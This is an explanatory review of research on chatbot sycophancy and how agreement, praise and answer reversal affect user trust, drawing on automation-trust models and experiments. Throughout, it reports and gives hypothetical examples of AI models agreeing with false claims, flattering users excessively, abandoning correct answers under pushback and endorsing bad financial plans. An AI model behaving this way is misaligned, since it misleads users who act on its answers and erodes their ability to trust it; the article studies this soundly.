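# How agreement and sycophancy affect user trust in chatbots

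## What sycophancy, trust and reliance mean

A chatbot is sycophantic when it agrees with, praises or validates a user more than the evidence, or an independent judgment, would warrant. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that learn to produce text from huge amounts of existing text. In ordinary English, "sycophancy" describes people. Most of the dictionary entries collected in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) concern people who flatter the rich or powerful because they want something from them. Nobody can observe what a chatbot wants, if it wants anything. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a review of 70 papers, therefore treats sycophancy as a pattern in a model's output and assumes nothing about motive.

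Suppose a user with a cold tells a chatbot, "I'm going to take the antibiotics left over from last winter, so I'll get over this faster." The user is mistaken, because viruses cause colds and antibiotics act on bacteria. The chatbot could agree and suggest taking the pills with food. It could praise the user for being proactive about their health without saying whether the pills will work. If it had already explained that antibiotics do nothing for a cold, and the user had replied "I don't think that's right", it could apologise and take the explanation back. Or it could disagree politely, saying that a cold is miserable and it's natural to want it gone, but these pills won't shorten it.

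### The forms of sycophancy

Agreeing that the pills will help is an example of *stance adaptation*, which means shifting the content of an answer toward the view the user has expressed. The shift can be partial, as when a chatbot that would normally say antibiotics do not help tells this user that opinions differ. LaMontagne reports in *AI Sycophancy* that researchers at the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy call such a departure from fact "numerical" sycophancy. They call the flattery and reassuring tone around an answer "verbal" sycophancy.

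*Praise* is complimentary language about the user or the user's ideas, whether or not the answer agrees with them. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) also separates praise from validating a feeling. "I understand why you feel that way" doesn't evaluate the user, while "That is a brilliant insight" does. Some praise is deserved, but praise that suits a five-year-old who solves a simple sum would be odd for an engineer. The paper's measure therefore estimates how much praise a contribution warrants, given its quality and what one would expect of that user, and counts any praise beyond that amount as excess.

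By this measure, GPT-5.4 praised too much in 15.1% of its responses and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 12.0%. The rates were far higher when users offered moral reasoning (53.9% and 41.9%) than when they asked questions with a definite answer; on chemistry, Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate was only 0.3%. The models' praise also varied much less than it should have. With GPT-5.4, the tenth of contributions that deserved the most praise warranted nearly 200 times as much as the tenth that deserved the least, but received only about four times as much, so users can learn little from a compliment.

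Now suppose the user adds that their sister objected to the pills and that they shouted at her. A chatbot that replies "you were right to stand up for yourself" is approving of the user's behavior without endorsing any claim about medicine. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) named this *social sycophancy*, which means affirming the user's actions, perspective or self-image, as distinct from agreeing with a factual claim. A chatbot can even flatter users by contradicting them, as when a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and it answers that their actions made sense.

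*Answer reversal* is replacing an earlier answer after the user objects, without new evidence or argument. Changing an answer is correct when the user supplies relevant new evidence, such as a doctor's finding of a bacterial infection. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested for reversal by asking chatbots factual questions and then objecting: "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Ye and colleagues asked 106 experts to rate 24 behaviours, and the experts rated giving up a correct answer under such pressure as the most sycophantic. They disagreed about much else. On a scale from −3 to +3, their average rating was 1.74 for unwarranted praise and 0.21 for language that merely conveys deference.

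The forms of sycophancy are also largely separate inside the models. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) recorded the numbers a model computes internally while it produces responses with and without a given behaviour. They then added the average difference between the two sets to the model's internal numbers as it ran. In the model Qwen3-30B, doing this for agreement with false claims changed the rate of that behaviour by 16.6 percentage points on average. The rates of praise and of agreement with true claims changed by at most about 1 point on average.

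A developer could thus stop a model from agreeing with errors without reducing its flattery. Published tests already disagree about which models are most sycophantic, because they measure different forms of sycophancy. Ye and colleagues note that Google's Gemini was the most sycophantic model on a test of giving way to factual objections and the least on a test of social sycophancy. An experiment on how one form affects trust is therefore weak evidence about the others.

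### When agreement is not sycophancy

If the user had said that antibiotics would *not* help, "yes, that's right" would be the correct reply. Counting how often a chatbot agrees is therefore not enough to measure sycophancy. An experiment also needs a known correct answer or another standard that does not depend on the user's opinion.

The clearest examples of sycophancy come from arithmetic. In 2025, Vennemeyer and colleagues tested models with user claims such as 18 − 12 = 5. They kept a question only if the model answered it correctly when no user had given an opinion, because otherwise an inability to subtract would look like sycophancy.

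Personal conflicts have no objectively correct answer, so Cheng and colleagues compared language models' responses with the judgments of a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose 2,000 posts on which the community had decided that the writer was in the wrong. On average, eleven models told the writer they were not at fault in 51% of these cases. The community's judgment is a less certain standard than the correct answer to an arithmetic problem, though it is still independent of the person asking. Voters hear only one side of the story, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their human comparisons probably reflect American norms.

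Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, propose a rule for less obvious cases. A response is sycophantic only if it meets three conditions:

- the user gave a cue, such as a belief, a preference or a view of themselves;
- the response moved toward that cue;
- the move damaged the response as a source of information, for instance by dropping a needed correction or overstating how certain something is.

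Sympathy for someone with a bad cold passes this test, and so does changing an answer in light of new evidence. The third condition decides most cases and requires judgment. Li and colleagues have so far tried the rule on only 48 items.

Research can show that users' trust in a chatbot is misplaced only if it has a standard for judging the chatbot's agreement. A user who trusts a chatbot more after it agrees with a correct statement has made no mistake. Without a standard, an experiment that compares agreeing and disagreeing chatbots on matters of opinion can show only how agreement affects trust.

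### Liking, satisfaction, trust and reliance

Experiments need to distinguish five concepts that people mix together in everyday speech. *Liking* is a warm feeling toward the chatbot. *Satisfaction* is the judgment that a conversation went well or gave the user what they wanted. *Perceived trustworthiness* is what the user believes about the chatbot's qualities, such as its competence and honesty. *Trust* is the willingness, based on those beliefs, to depend on the chatbot when its answer may be wrong and the user would bear the consequences. *Reliance* is observable behaviour, namely consulting the chatbot or letting its answer determine one's own.

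Jaidka and Cai (2026), in *Why we believe chatbots*, make similar distinctions. They start from older work in psychology that defines trust as accepting vulnerability to a person one cannot monitor or control. For chatbots, they define trust as willingness to accept and act on the output without checking it independently. Someone who enjoys talking to a chatbot but checks everything it says does not trust it in this sense.

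Suppose the chatbot approves of the plan in the earlier example of the user with a cold. The user enjoys the conversation, gives it five stars and thinks the chatbot knows about medicine, but calls a pharmacist before taking anything. Liking, satisfaction and perceived trustworthiness are all high, yet the user is not willing to depend on the answer and does not act on it. A questionnaire about the conversation would not show this. People can also rely on AI more than they trust it. Jaidka and Cai cite a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, in which two thirds used AI regularly but fewer than half were willing to trust it. They attribute heavy use more to convenience than to confidence.

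Whether more trust is good depends on how reliable the chatbot is. *Calibrated trust* rises and falls with that reliability. When trust is poorly calibrated, users may over-rely on the chatbot by accepting a wrong answer, or under-rely on it by dismissing a right one. Someone who hears the polite correction about antibiotics and takes the pills anyway has under-relied, because the correction was right.

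### How training on human ratings can reward agreement

A common training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, partly explains sycophancy. People compare pairs of responses and pick the one they prefer. The developer trains a second model, the preference model, to predict their choices, then adjusts the chatbot so that its responses score highly with the preference model. If people tend to pick responses that match their views, agreement raises a response's score whether or not the response is accurate.

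In 2023, Sharma and colleagues looked for this tendency in 15,000 pairs of responses from a dataset owned by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. They had GPT-4 describe the responses using 23 features, then estimated which features predicted people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was among the strongest predictors. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about 6%. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen.

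When tested on popular misconceptions, the preference model used to train Claude 2 scored persuasive agreement with the misconception above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. A correction that explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than agreement, but on the hardest misconceptions agreement scored higher 45% of the time.

Newer evidence suggests that human raters are less to blame. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three sets of human ratings. In the Anthropic data, people preferred the more agreeable of two responses 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between models, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries. The preference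 for agreement was often largest when the user was right, but there were exceptions, such as a 23.4-point gap for invalid moral or interpersonal claims in Chatbot Arena.

Other parts of the process can also increase unwarranted agreement. Developers can have an AI model grade responses in place of people, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that an AI-written grading guide for "supportiveness" rewarded responses that validate the user's views. Training one small model with guides that stressed such values led to about 3 points more unwarranted agreement than training it with guides that stressed the opposite values. Placing a short profile of the user directly before the question raised unwarranted agreement by an average of 7 points across 14 finished models.

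These findings don't rule out the ratings as a cause of sycophancy, because Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on the ratings, and training may amplify a small preference. In a survey by Ye and colleagues, published some months earlier, 88.7% of specialists agreed that learning from human preferences is the primary cause.

### Conflicting findings on trust

If people favour agreement when they compare responses, we would expect them to trust an agreeable chatbot more. Cheng and colleagues found that participants trusted a chatbot that took their side in a personal conflict more than one that did not, even though the agreeable chatbot left them less willing to repair the relationship. Other experiments, however, have found that agreement lowers trust. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after users objected to how agreeable the model had become.

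Some users like sycophancy, while others say it undermines their trust. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined online discussions of ChatGPT. About 10% expressed positive feelings about sycophancy or related behaviour, while 1.3% reported that it had created a problem of trust. One user wrote, "I can't trust its evaluation." Without a comparison group, these counts cannot show which reaction is typical.

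*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared several versions of one model, including a *default chatbot* with no added instructions to be more or less agreeable. Participants trusted a version told to put accuracy ahead of agreement less than they trusted the default, but they did not trust the versions told to be more agreeable any more than the default. This result does not fit either account neatly.

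The choice of comparison may account for some of the conflict. Cheng and colleagues compared a chatbot that endorsed the user's behaviour with one that did not. A default chatbot already agrees with users a good deal, so extra agreement has much less room to raise trust when the comparison is with the default.

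## Why research on trust in automation left out agreement

Researchers have studied trust in machines since the 1980s, long before chatbots were widely used. Their experiments mostly involved machines that reported on the world or acted in it, such as alarms, autopilots, robots, and decision aids, which are programs that recommend a diagnosis or a course of action. Researchers worried that operators might trust a machine too much and stop checking it, or trust it too little and switch it off.

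A fire alarm can miss a fire or give a false alarm. Experimenters can set how often each error happens, have people work with the alarm, and then ask how much they trust it. The same design works for any machine whose output is either right or wrong. Trust generally falls as errors become more frequent, and unpredictable behavior also lowers it. According to *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011), the US military deployed a robot called SWORD to Iraq in 2007, but soldiers never used it in the field because malfunctions had made it move unexpectedly. SWORD could not express a view, so it could not agree or disagree with the soldiers.

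### How the main reviews sort influences on trust

Hancock and colleagues did a meta-analysis of trust in robots, calculating average effects from 10 papers that reported correlations and 11 that reported experiments. They sorted the *antecedents of trust*, the factors that change how much people trust a system, into three groups. Robot factors include performance (reliability, predictability, false alarms) and attributes such as personality and human-like appearance. Human factors include expertise, workload and self-confidence. Environmental factors include the type of task and features of the team, such as its culture.

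*A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (Schaefer et al., 2016) extended the work from robots to automation in general. It included 30 studies that compared groups or conditions and 16 that reported correlations. The table gives the average effects from both meta-analyses. Correlations run from −1 to 1. The other figures are differences in average trust, measured in standard deviations, where 0.5 counts as a medium effect and 0.8 as a large one.

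| Factor | Robots: correlation (Hancock and colleagues) | Robots: difference (Hancock and colleagues) | Automation: correlation (Schaefer and colleagues) | Automation: difference (Schaefer and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine, overall | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| Machine performance | 0.34 | 0.71 | – | – |
| Machine attributes | 0.03 | 0.47 | – | – |
| Human | 0.09 | −0.02 | 0.16 | 0.49 |
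| Environment | 0.11 | 0.47 | too few studies | too few studies |

In the robot studies, performance had the largest effect of any specific type of factor, but the figure of 0.71 comes from only two experiments. Hancock, Billings and colleagues list them in a longer version of the analysis for the US Army Research Laboratory, *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Human-Robot Trust* (2011). One experiment varied reliability. The other varied how the robots behaved, and people trusted slow robots more than fast ones. Only the first experiment therefore provides evidence about errors, and its effect of reliability ranged from −0.08 to 1.12 depending on the comparison.

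These averages depend heavily on what researchers happened to have studied, as the row for human factors shows. In 2011 the experimental effect was almost zero, but it was based on two studies, and Hancock and colleagues warned that it did not mean human characteristics were unimportant. Five years later, across a wider range of machines, the effect was 0.49. Agreement may be missing from the table because nobody had tested it.

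Later meta-analyses kept the same basic categories. *Evolving Trust in Robots* (Hancock, Kessler et al., 2021) updated the robot review and found more factors that influence trust, again divided among the human, the robot and the context. *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Kaplan, Kessler et al., 2021) applied the same division to 65 articles on AI and compared four uses, including chatbots. All the categories it examined predicted trust. The individual predictors included reliability and anthropomorphism (how human-like the AI seems), and Kaplan and colleagues point out that some predictors are unrelated to how well the AI performs. Sycophancy could well be another such predictor.

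In *Trust in AI*, a talk about that analysis, Hancock (2021) explained that the broad categories came from the earlier model and the more specific ones from the topics the literature covered. A behavior that few experiments had examined was therefore unlikely to get its own category. He also warned that designers could use the model to increase trust "even in malevolent systems".

In *Trust in automation* (2015), Hoff and Bashir reviewed 127 studies from January 2002 to June 2013 and organised the field differently, into three layers of trust. Dispositional trust reflects a person's lasting tendencies, situational trust reflects the task and circumstances, and learned trust comes from experience with a particular system. Learned trust could include the effects of agreement, because users find out how agreeable a chatbot is by using it. But the review included only experiments in which people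 used an automated system to achieve a goal, a requirement that fits diagnosing an engine fault better than seeking approval for how one acted in a family argument.

### The nearest entries to agreement

Hancock, Billings and colleagues do not include agreement or flattery among the factors they describe in the 2011 reports. They also did not include either among the 21 terms, from "false alarm" to "robot personality", that they combined with "robot" and "trust" to search for studies. The tables in the army report show that they did include some similar things.

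One entry is communication, which the report places under the environment as a feature of teamwork. Its four experimental effects are small, between 0.04 and 0.20. Three come from an experiment involving explicit and implicit communication. A robot can state a recommendation outright or hint at it, and either way the recommendation may contradict what the listener thinks.

Similarity appears as in-group membership, meaning whether a person regards the robot as part of their own group. Its correlation with trust ranged from 0.07 to 0.46 across two studies. Shared group membership is a kind of similarity, but members of the same group can disagree about a particular question.

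The results for robot personality vary widely, with correlations from −0.48 to 0.73. In one home-robot experiment, people trusted a socially unintelligent robot more than a socially intelligent one. Part of the problem is that "personality" covers many things. Rau, Li and Li's 2009 experiment on communication style and culture appears in the tables under robot personality, attitudes towards robots and culture, but not under communication. Someone looking for the effect of how a robot talks would have to search several categories, and still wouldn't learn whether people's trust depends on the robot agreeing with them.

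### Agreement depends on the user and the answer together

A scheme that assigns each factor in trust to the human, the machine or the setting has no obvious place for agreement, because agreement is a relation between a user's view and a chatbot's output. The same chatbot can tell two users that "Antibiotics won't help a cold" and agree with one while contradicting the other. By contrast, one can measure a machine's reliability without knowing who will use it, and a person's self-confidence without knowing which machine they will use.

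Researchers studying older machines also had little reason to consider agreement. A smoke alarm responds to smoke, and its signal may match or contradict what the operator believes, but the belief has no influence on the alarm. Stance adaptation requires a machine that takes in what the user thinks, as a chatbot does when it receives the user's opinion as part of its input and changes its answer to suit it.

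Even so, experiments on reliability must often have changed agreement by accident. Suppose an operator and a machine each answer the same yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent. If the operator is right with probability *p* and the machine with probability *r*, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement rate = *pr* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)

An operator who is right 80% of the time will agree with a machine that is right 60% of the time on 56% of questions. If the experimenter raises the machine's reliability to 90%, they will agree on 74%. A participant who trusts the better machine more may be reacting to its accuracy, to the more frequent agreement, or to both. The experimenter can separate these only by recording what participants thought before they saw the machine's answer. Some experiments on decision aids compared advice that matched a person's own judgment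 with advice that did not. In many alarm studies the problem hardly arises, because people have no opinion until the alarm sounds.

When a machine always agrees with its operator, its rate of agreement no longer indicates how reliable it is. With the same operator, who is right on 80% of questions, the machine is also right on 80%, so the operator gains no accuracy by consulting it.

The three-part scheme made agreement easy to overlook, but a shortage of experiments was probably the larger obstacle. Hancock, Billings and colleagues classified two other relations, in-group membership and shared mental models (a common understanding of the task among team members), as team features under the environment. They could have put agreement there too. Hancock also told the 2021 audience that trust requires at least two entities and a channel of communication between them. But the army report's tables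 contain no results for shared mental models, the factor closest to two parties thinking alike.

Yu (2025), in *Three Essays on Trust in Artificial Intelligence in the Organizational Context*, examines a factor closer to agreement. Besides a meta-analysis of 120 studies, the thesis includes an experiment on personalisation, in which an AI gave people career recommendations and Yu varied how far it tailored the information to their characteristics or preferences. Like agreement, personalisation depends on the user as well as the output, since advice tailored to one person may not suit another. But advice can be personalised without agreeing with the user. A recommendation to become an accountant could fit someone's interests and skills and still contradict their conviction that they should be a singer.

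### Computers that praised their users

Some earlier machines did flatter people. In *Silicon sycophants*, Fogg and Nass (1997) tested whether flattery from a computer affects people as flattery from a person does. Forty-one participants worked with a computer on a cooperative task and, depending on their group, received sincere praise, flattery or generic feedback from it. Those who received flattery knew that it had nothing to do with how well they had done.

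Even so, flattered participants were in a better mood, thought they had performed better, rated the interaction more highly and regarded the computer more favourably than participants who got generic feedback. People who received sincere praise responded much like the flattered group, but with roughly 14 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference between the two. The comparison with generic feedback is more informative because it shows that people can respond warmly to a compliment they know is empty.

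Fogg and Nass's experiment belongs to a line of research called "computers are social actors", which is based on the idea that people apply social habits to machines that behave like humans. Jaidka and Cai use this research to explain trust in chatbots, arguing that users take politeness and responsiveness as signs of competence. If they are right, pleasant treatment could raise trust as well as liking. Fogg and Nass did not test the effect on trust, since the outcomes they report are mood, self-rated performance and opinions of the interaction and the computer. In *AI's Honey Trap*, Mishra (2024) warned about chatbots that praise users and cited his own 2006 study on emotional feedback from computers. That study also concerned mood and perceived ability.

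Other researchers studied automation etiquette, or whether machines follow the rules of polite behavior that people expect of one another. A 2004 paper by Parasuraman and Miller is an early example. The army report cites it as evidence that people tend to trust a polite robot and that politeness can compensate for low reliability. If this holds generally, it is a serious problem for calibrated trust, because good manners would hide errors that ought to make users more careful. But a chatbot can be polite without agreeing, as the one in the earlier example was when it told the user that leftover antibiotics would not shorten a cold.

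The meta-analyses largely left out both lines of work. Hancock, Billings and colleagues required each study to concern a robot and to measure trust directly as an outcome. They first collected 168 articles, then dropped 78 about trust in something other than robots, such as people, computers or other automation, and another 23 that did not measure trust. An experiment on how much people like a desktop computer that compliments them meets neither requirement. The army report mentions Parasuraman and Miller's paper in its discussion of robot personality but does not use it in calculating any average effect. For their review of AI, Kaplan and colleagues likewise accepted only articles with trust in AI as an outcome. These rules were sensible because liking is not trust, but they excluded the best-known experiment on flattery by a computer.

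The division between disciplines also contributed. Communication researchers have long studied flattery and ingratiation between people, as *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) points out, though they seldom call it sycophancy. They treat it as strategic behavior, which a person uses to get something. That idea doesn't fit an alarm or an autopilot well, so the engineers and psychologists who studied such equipment had little reason to borrow it.

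Experiments now deliberately vary a chatbot's social manner. In *Building and Repairing Trust in Chatbots*, Mou, Ye and Ma (2026) had 132 students in Shanghai play a seven-round investment game. In each round, the students decided how many of 100 virtual coins to entrust to a chatbot called Tobi, whose replies actually came from a research assistant in a nearby room. Tobi behaved like a friend to half the students and spoke to them as equals. It behaved like a humble, obedient servant to the others and called them "master".

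Students entrusted more coins to Tobi when it treated them as equals, like a friend, than when it was servile. They also cut their investments less when the friendly version lost money, which the researchers had arranged to happen in the fourth and sixth rounds. There was no neutral version, so it isn't clear whether friendliness raised trust or servility lowered it. The experiment also doesn't show how agreement affects trust, because it varied how Tobi addressed the students, not whether it endorsed their opinions about what to buy.

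### What a meta-analysis of agreement would have to record

A reviewer who wanted to add agreement could not simply give it a new row between reliability and anthropomorphism. Suppose that agreement raises trust by 0.4 standard deviations in an experiment where users are right, and lowers it by 0.4 in another where they are wrong and discover the error. The average is zero, although agreement mattered in both. To avoid this, the reviewer would have to record several things about each comparison:

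- whether the user was right, wrong, or giving an opinion on a matter with no correct answer, and whether they later learned which;
- which form the behavior took, such as stance adaptation, praise, social sycophancy or answer reversal;
- whether the system adapted its answer to the user's view or would have given the same answer anyway;
- what the agreeable system was compared with, for instance a system that disagreed, a neutral one or a default chatbot;
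- whether the outcome was liking, perceived trustworthiness, trust or reliance.

The third item matters because experimenters can produce agreement without adaptation, by assigning participants to a chatbot whose fixed answers match their opinions. This design isolates the effect of hearing one's own view, but it cannot show how people react when they see a chatbot change its answer to agree with them.

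Reviewers already do this kind of work for other variables. Yu tested whether effects on trust depend on how researchers measured it, whether the AI has a body or a visible form, and how and where the study took place. Measurement needs particular care with agreement. Hancock and colleagues noted that researchers had measured trust in robots almost entirely by asking people once, after a single interaction. If a chatbot agreed with the user, then praised them and finally abandoned a correct answer, researchers can't tell from a single questionnaire score at the end which of the three changed the user's trust, or whether one raised it and another lowered it.

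## Where agreement fits in the standard models of trust

Agreement could change what a user believes about a chatbot's knowledge, goodwill or honesty, and one of these beliefs can change without the others. Two widely used models separate them, one about trust in people and the other about trust in machines. Neither model covers chatbots that agree too readily, so the predictions below are inferences from the models' definitions.

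### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, wrote about managers, employees and colleagues. They treat trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, which depends partly on a person's general readiness to trust others, and partly on three beliefs about the other party:

- *Ability* is the set of "skills, competencies, and characteristics that enable a party to have influence" in a specific domain. A brilliant engineer may be hopeless with customers.
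- *Benevolence* is how far the other party seems to "want to do good to the trustor, aside from an egocentric profit motive". Their example is a mentor who helps a protégé without having to and without reward.
- *Integrity* is the perception that the other party "adheres to a set of principles that the trustor finds acceptable".

Suppose a user asks a chatbot what to do with their savings, and it recommends spreading the money across many companies. The user replies that they believe in loyalty and would rather put everything into their employer's shares. The chatbot answers, "That makes sense. You know the company better than any fund manager, and loyalty like yours is worth acting on." This is bad advice, because the user could lose both their job and their savings if the company fails. The user has also given no new information about the company, only an opinion.

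The reply may still raise the user's estimate of the chatbot's ability. Someone who already thinks the shares are a good buy tends to see an adviser who agrees as well informed. The reply may also seem benevolent because it supports the user, although a mentor who cared about the user's future would probably have warned them.

Perceived integrity could rise or fall, because it depends on both whether the user finds the chatbot's principles acceptable and whether the chatbot adheres to them. The user approves of loyalty, so the principle is acceptable. But the chatbot abandoned its earlier principle, spreading the risk, after a single remark, and a user who notices this has reason to doubt that it adheres to any principle. If it had favoured the employer's shares from the start, it would have seemed to share the user's values just as much, without being inconsistent. The model therefore predicts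 that stance adaptation leads to less perceived integrity than agreement from the start, provided users notice the change.

Mayer and colleagues describe a manager who looks after one employee at other people's expense. The employee has good evidence of the manager's benevolence, but may wonder when the manager will betray them too. A user who sees a chatbot take the opposite side for someone else is in a similar position.

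### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, adapted these ideas to machines. (Hoff and Bashir's later review has the same main title.) They define trust as an attitude: the belief that an agent will help achieve one's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. They also divide the information behind it into three parts:

- *Performance* is "the current and historical operation of the automation", including its reliability, predictability and ability. It describes what the machine does.
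- *Process* is how far the machine's algorithms are "appropriate for the situation" and able to achieve the operator's goals. It describes how the machine works.
- *Purpose* is how far people are using the machine "within the realm of the designers' intent". It describes why the machine exists.

Lee and See match performance with ability, process with integrity, and purpose with benevolence. These matches are inexact for sycophancy. For example, Lee and See list shared values under purpose, while Mayer and colleagues compare them to integrity. The same remark about loyalty should therefore raise purpose in Lee and See's model and integrity in Mayer and colleagues' model.

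The savings advice will look like good performance until the employer's shares fall, which may take years or never happen. Performance also depends on what the user wanted. The chatbot performed well if they wanted encouragement but badly if they wanted a safe place for their money.

The process is bad whatever happens to the shares, because the user's opinion determined the answer. Sound financial advice would take account of how much the user already depends on this employer. But the user sees only the text. Lee and See note that people fill such gaps by inferring how a machine works from what it does, and what its designers intended from how it works. A user who mistakenly thinks the advice is right may therefore conclude, also mistakenly, that the chatbot reasoned well and that its developer built it to advise people well.

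As for purpose, a developer may want a chatbot both to inform and to please people, and training on human ratings can reward it for pleasing them. A user who understood this could reasonably trust the chatbot to be encouraging but not trust it with decisions about their savings.

### What should change when the user learns why the chatbot agreed

If the user then discovers that the chatbot endorses almost any investment plan users propose, perceived benevolence should fall under Mayer and colleagues' definitions, because benevolence implies some attachment to the particular person and the chatbot supports everyone. Perceived integrity should also fall, since few people would accept "agree with the customer" as an adviser's guiding principle.

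Perceived ability should fall less. The user no longer takes the chatbot's agreement as evidence of knowledge, but it did explain at the start why people spread their savings. The user might even decide that it knew the right answer and dropped it, which would leave its perceived ability intact and make its integrity look worse.

In Lee and See's model, a user who discovers that a chatbot is sycophantic mainly learns that its process is bad. The user should now expect poor performance whenever they have revealed an opinion, but has little reason to doubt the chatbot's translation of a letter. Lee and See call trust that distinguishes between a machine's functions *functionally specific*. Mayer and colleagues tie ability to a domain but do not limit integrity in the same way, so a user who doubts the chatbot's integrity could come to distrust its translation too. An experimenter could test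 this by showing people sycophantic financial advice and then asking whether they would rely on the same chatbot to translate.

How far overall trust falls also depends on how the beliefs combine. Zheng, Wang and Pinto (2023), in *When Does Competence Matter?*, found that competence raises trust only when people think well of the other party's character. They describe the relationship as multiplicative, whereas most researchers treat it as additive. Suppose a user rates a chatbot's competence at 0.9, and their rating of its character drops from 0.8 to 0.2. If trust is the average of the two ratings, it falls from 0.85 to 0.55. If trust is their product, it falls from 0.72 to 0.18, despite the high competence rating.

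Mayer and colleagues also propose that integrity matters most early in a relationship, before there is much evidence of benevolence, and that benevolence matters more later. If so, a conspicuous change of position should damage trust most in a first conversation. Trust in machines may not develop in this order, however. Lee and See cite an experiment in which operators who had read a description of a machine's purpose trusted that purpose highly before they had much experience of its performance. People who have heard that a chatbot is a "helpful assistant" might also trust its purpose from the start.

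### The Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust

To test such predictions, researchers need a questionnaire that measures each belief separately. Cheng and colleagues used the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT), which the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman designed for rating people, robots, AI and animals. Respondents rate how well words such as "reliable" and "sincere" describe the agent, from 0 ("not at all") to 7 ("very"). They can also answer "Does Not Fit", which counts as missing data.

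The first version, which Ullman and Malle (2019) published as *MDMT*, had 16 items and no benevolence scale. Ullman added one, as described in *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)* (Malle and Ullman, 2023). He asked 92 people to sort 41 trust-related terms into two to six groups, and 74% used at least four. The groupings supported five subscales under two broader factors, *performance trust* (belief in an agent's capability and dependability) and *moral trust* (belief in its honesty and goodwill).

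The table gives the current items, as listed in *Tactile interaction with social robots influences attitudes and behaviour* (2024), and each item's closest match in each model.

| Factor | Subscale | Items | Mayer and colleagues | Lee and See |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance trust | Reliable | reliable, predictable, dependable, consistent | ability, partly integrity | performance, partly process |
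| Performance trust | Competent | competent, skilled, capable, meticulous | ability | performance |
| Moral trust | Ethical | ethical, principled, moral, has integrity | integrity | process, loosely |
| Moral trust | Transparent | transparent, genuine, sincere, candid | integrity | process, loosely |
| Moral trust | Benevolent | benevolent, kind, considerate, has goodwill | benevolence | purpose |

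The mismatches affect how to interpret the scores. The MDMT counts "consistent" as part of performance trust, but Mayer and colleagues treat consistency as evidence of integrity. A chatbot that changes its position could therefore score lower on performance trust even though the failure is one of integrity.

A chatbot that always agrees is very predictable, but Mayer and colleagues argue that predictability isn't enough for trust. They give the example of a boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news. Employees know what this boss will do, so they keep quiet.

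The MDMT's subscales also do not measure whether the chatbot's way of reaching an answer suits the task. The "Transparent" subscale comes closest, but its items concern candour, and a user who cannot see the process may find a sycophantic chatbot candid. Malle and Ullman describe the MDMT as a measure of perceived trustworthiness, so a high score does not show that a user would risk their savings on the chatbot's answer.

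*Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2026) instead divides trust into cognitive trust, which covers expertise and reliability, and affective trust, which covers care and emotional bonds.

### Two routes to trust or one good impression

Cheng and colleagues found that sycophancy raised performance trust by 0.43 points and moral trust by 0.45 in live conversations about personal conflicts. Agreement might have made the chatbot seem both better informed and better intentioned. Or participants might have liked the conversation and so rated the chatbot higher on everything, which psychologists call a halo effect.

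Malle and Ullman report that correlations between the questionnaire's subscales are often above 0.5, which makes a halo effect plausible. In *Measuring Gains and Losses in Human-Robot Trust*, Ullman and Malle had 759 people read about a robot, rate it, learn that its behaviour had changed and rate it again. One robot chose airport travellers for pat-downs, and in one version it later began to disregard the airport's procedures. Ratings for reliability and capability moved together, as did those for ethics and sincerity, which supports grouping the four qualities into two factors. But information about one quality also changed ratings of the others, and Ullman and Malle called the similarity between the two factors "notable".

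Information about the robot's sincerity, such as whether it gave its real reason for choosing a traveller, had little effect on any of the ratings. If the same is true of chatbots, learning that one had a hidden reason for agreeing might affect trust less than the models suggest.

Moral trust and performance trust can still change by different amounts. When Cheng and colleagues told participants that a reply came from a person instead of an AI, moral trust rose by 1.09 points and performance trust by only 0.56. In another study by Ullman, information about an agent's kindness changed scores on the Benevolent subscale more than scores on the other four. *Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (2023) reports that moral trust fell significantly after a robot violated people's trust, while performance trust did not. However, only 14 participants provided usable data, and the result for performance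 trust was close to significant.

The MDMT can detect a difference between the factors, so the nearly equal rises are probably not just a flaw in the questionnaire. A general good impression is the simpler explanation, because two separate routes would have to produce effects of about the same size by coincidence. That explanation is far from proven, but a researcher could test it directly with two chatbots. The first would confirm a user's factual claim but criticise their conduct, and the second would correct the claim but support their conduct. If there are two routes, the first chatbot should score higher on performance trust and the second on moral trust. If there is a single impression, whichever chatbot people liked more should score higher on both.

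Features of a single reply may also affect that impression differently. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, participants viewed a chatbot more favourably when it seemed excited and less favourably when it seemed obsequious, while uncritical agreement was not clearly linked to either view. However, they were reading other people's conversations, so the chatbot was not agreeing with the participants themselves.

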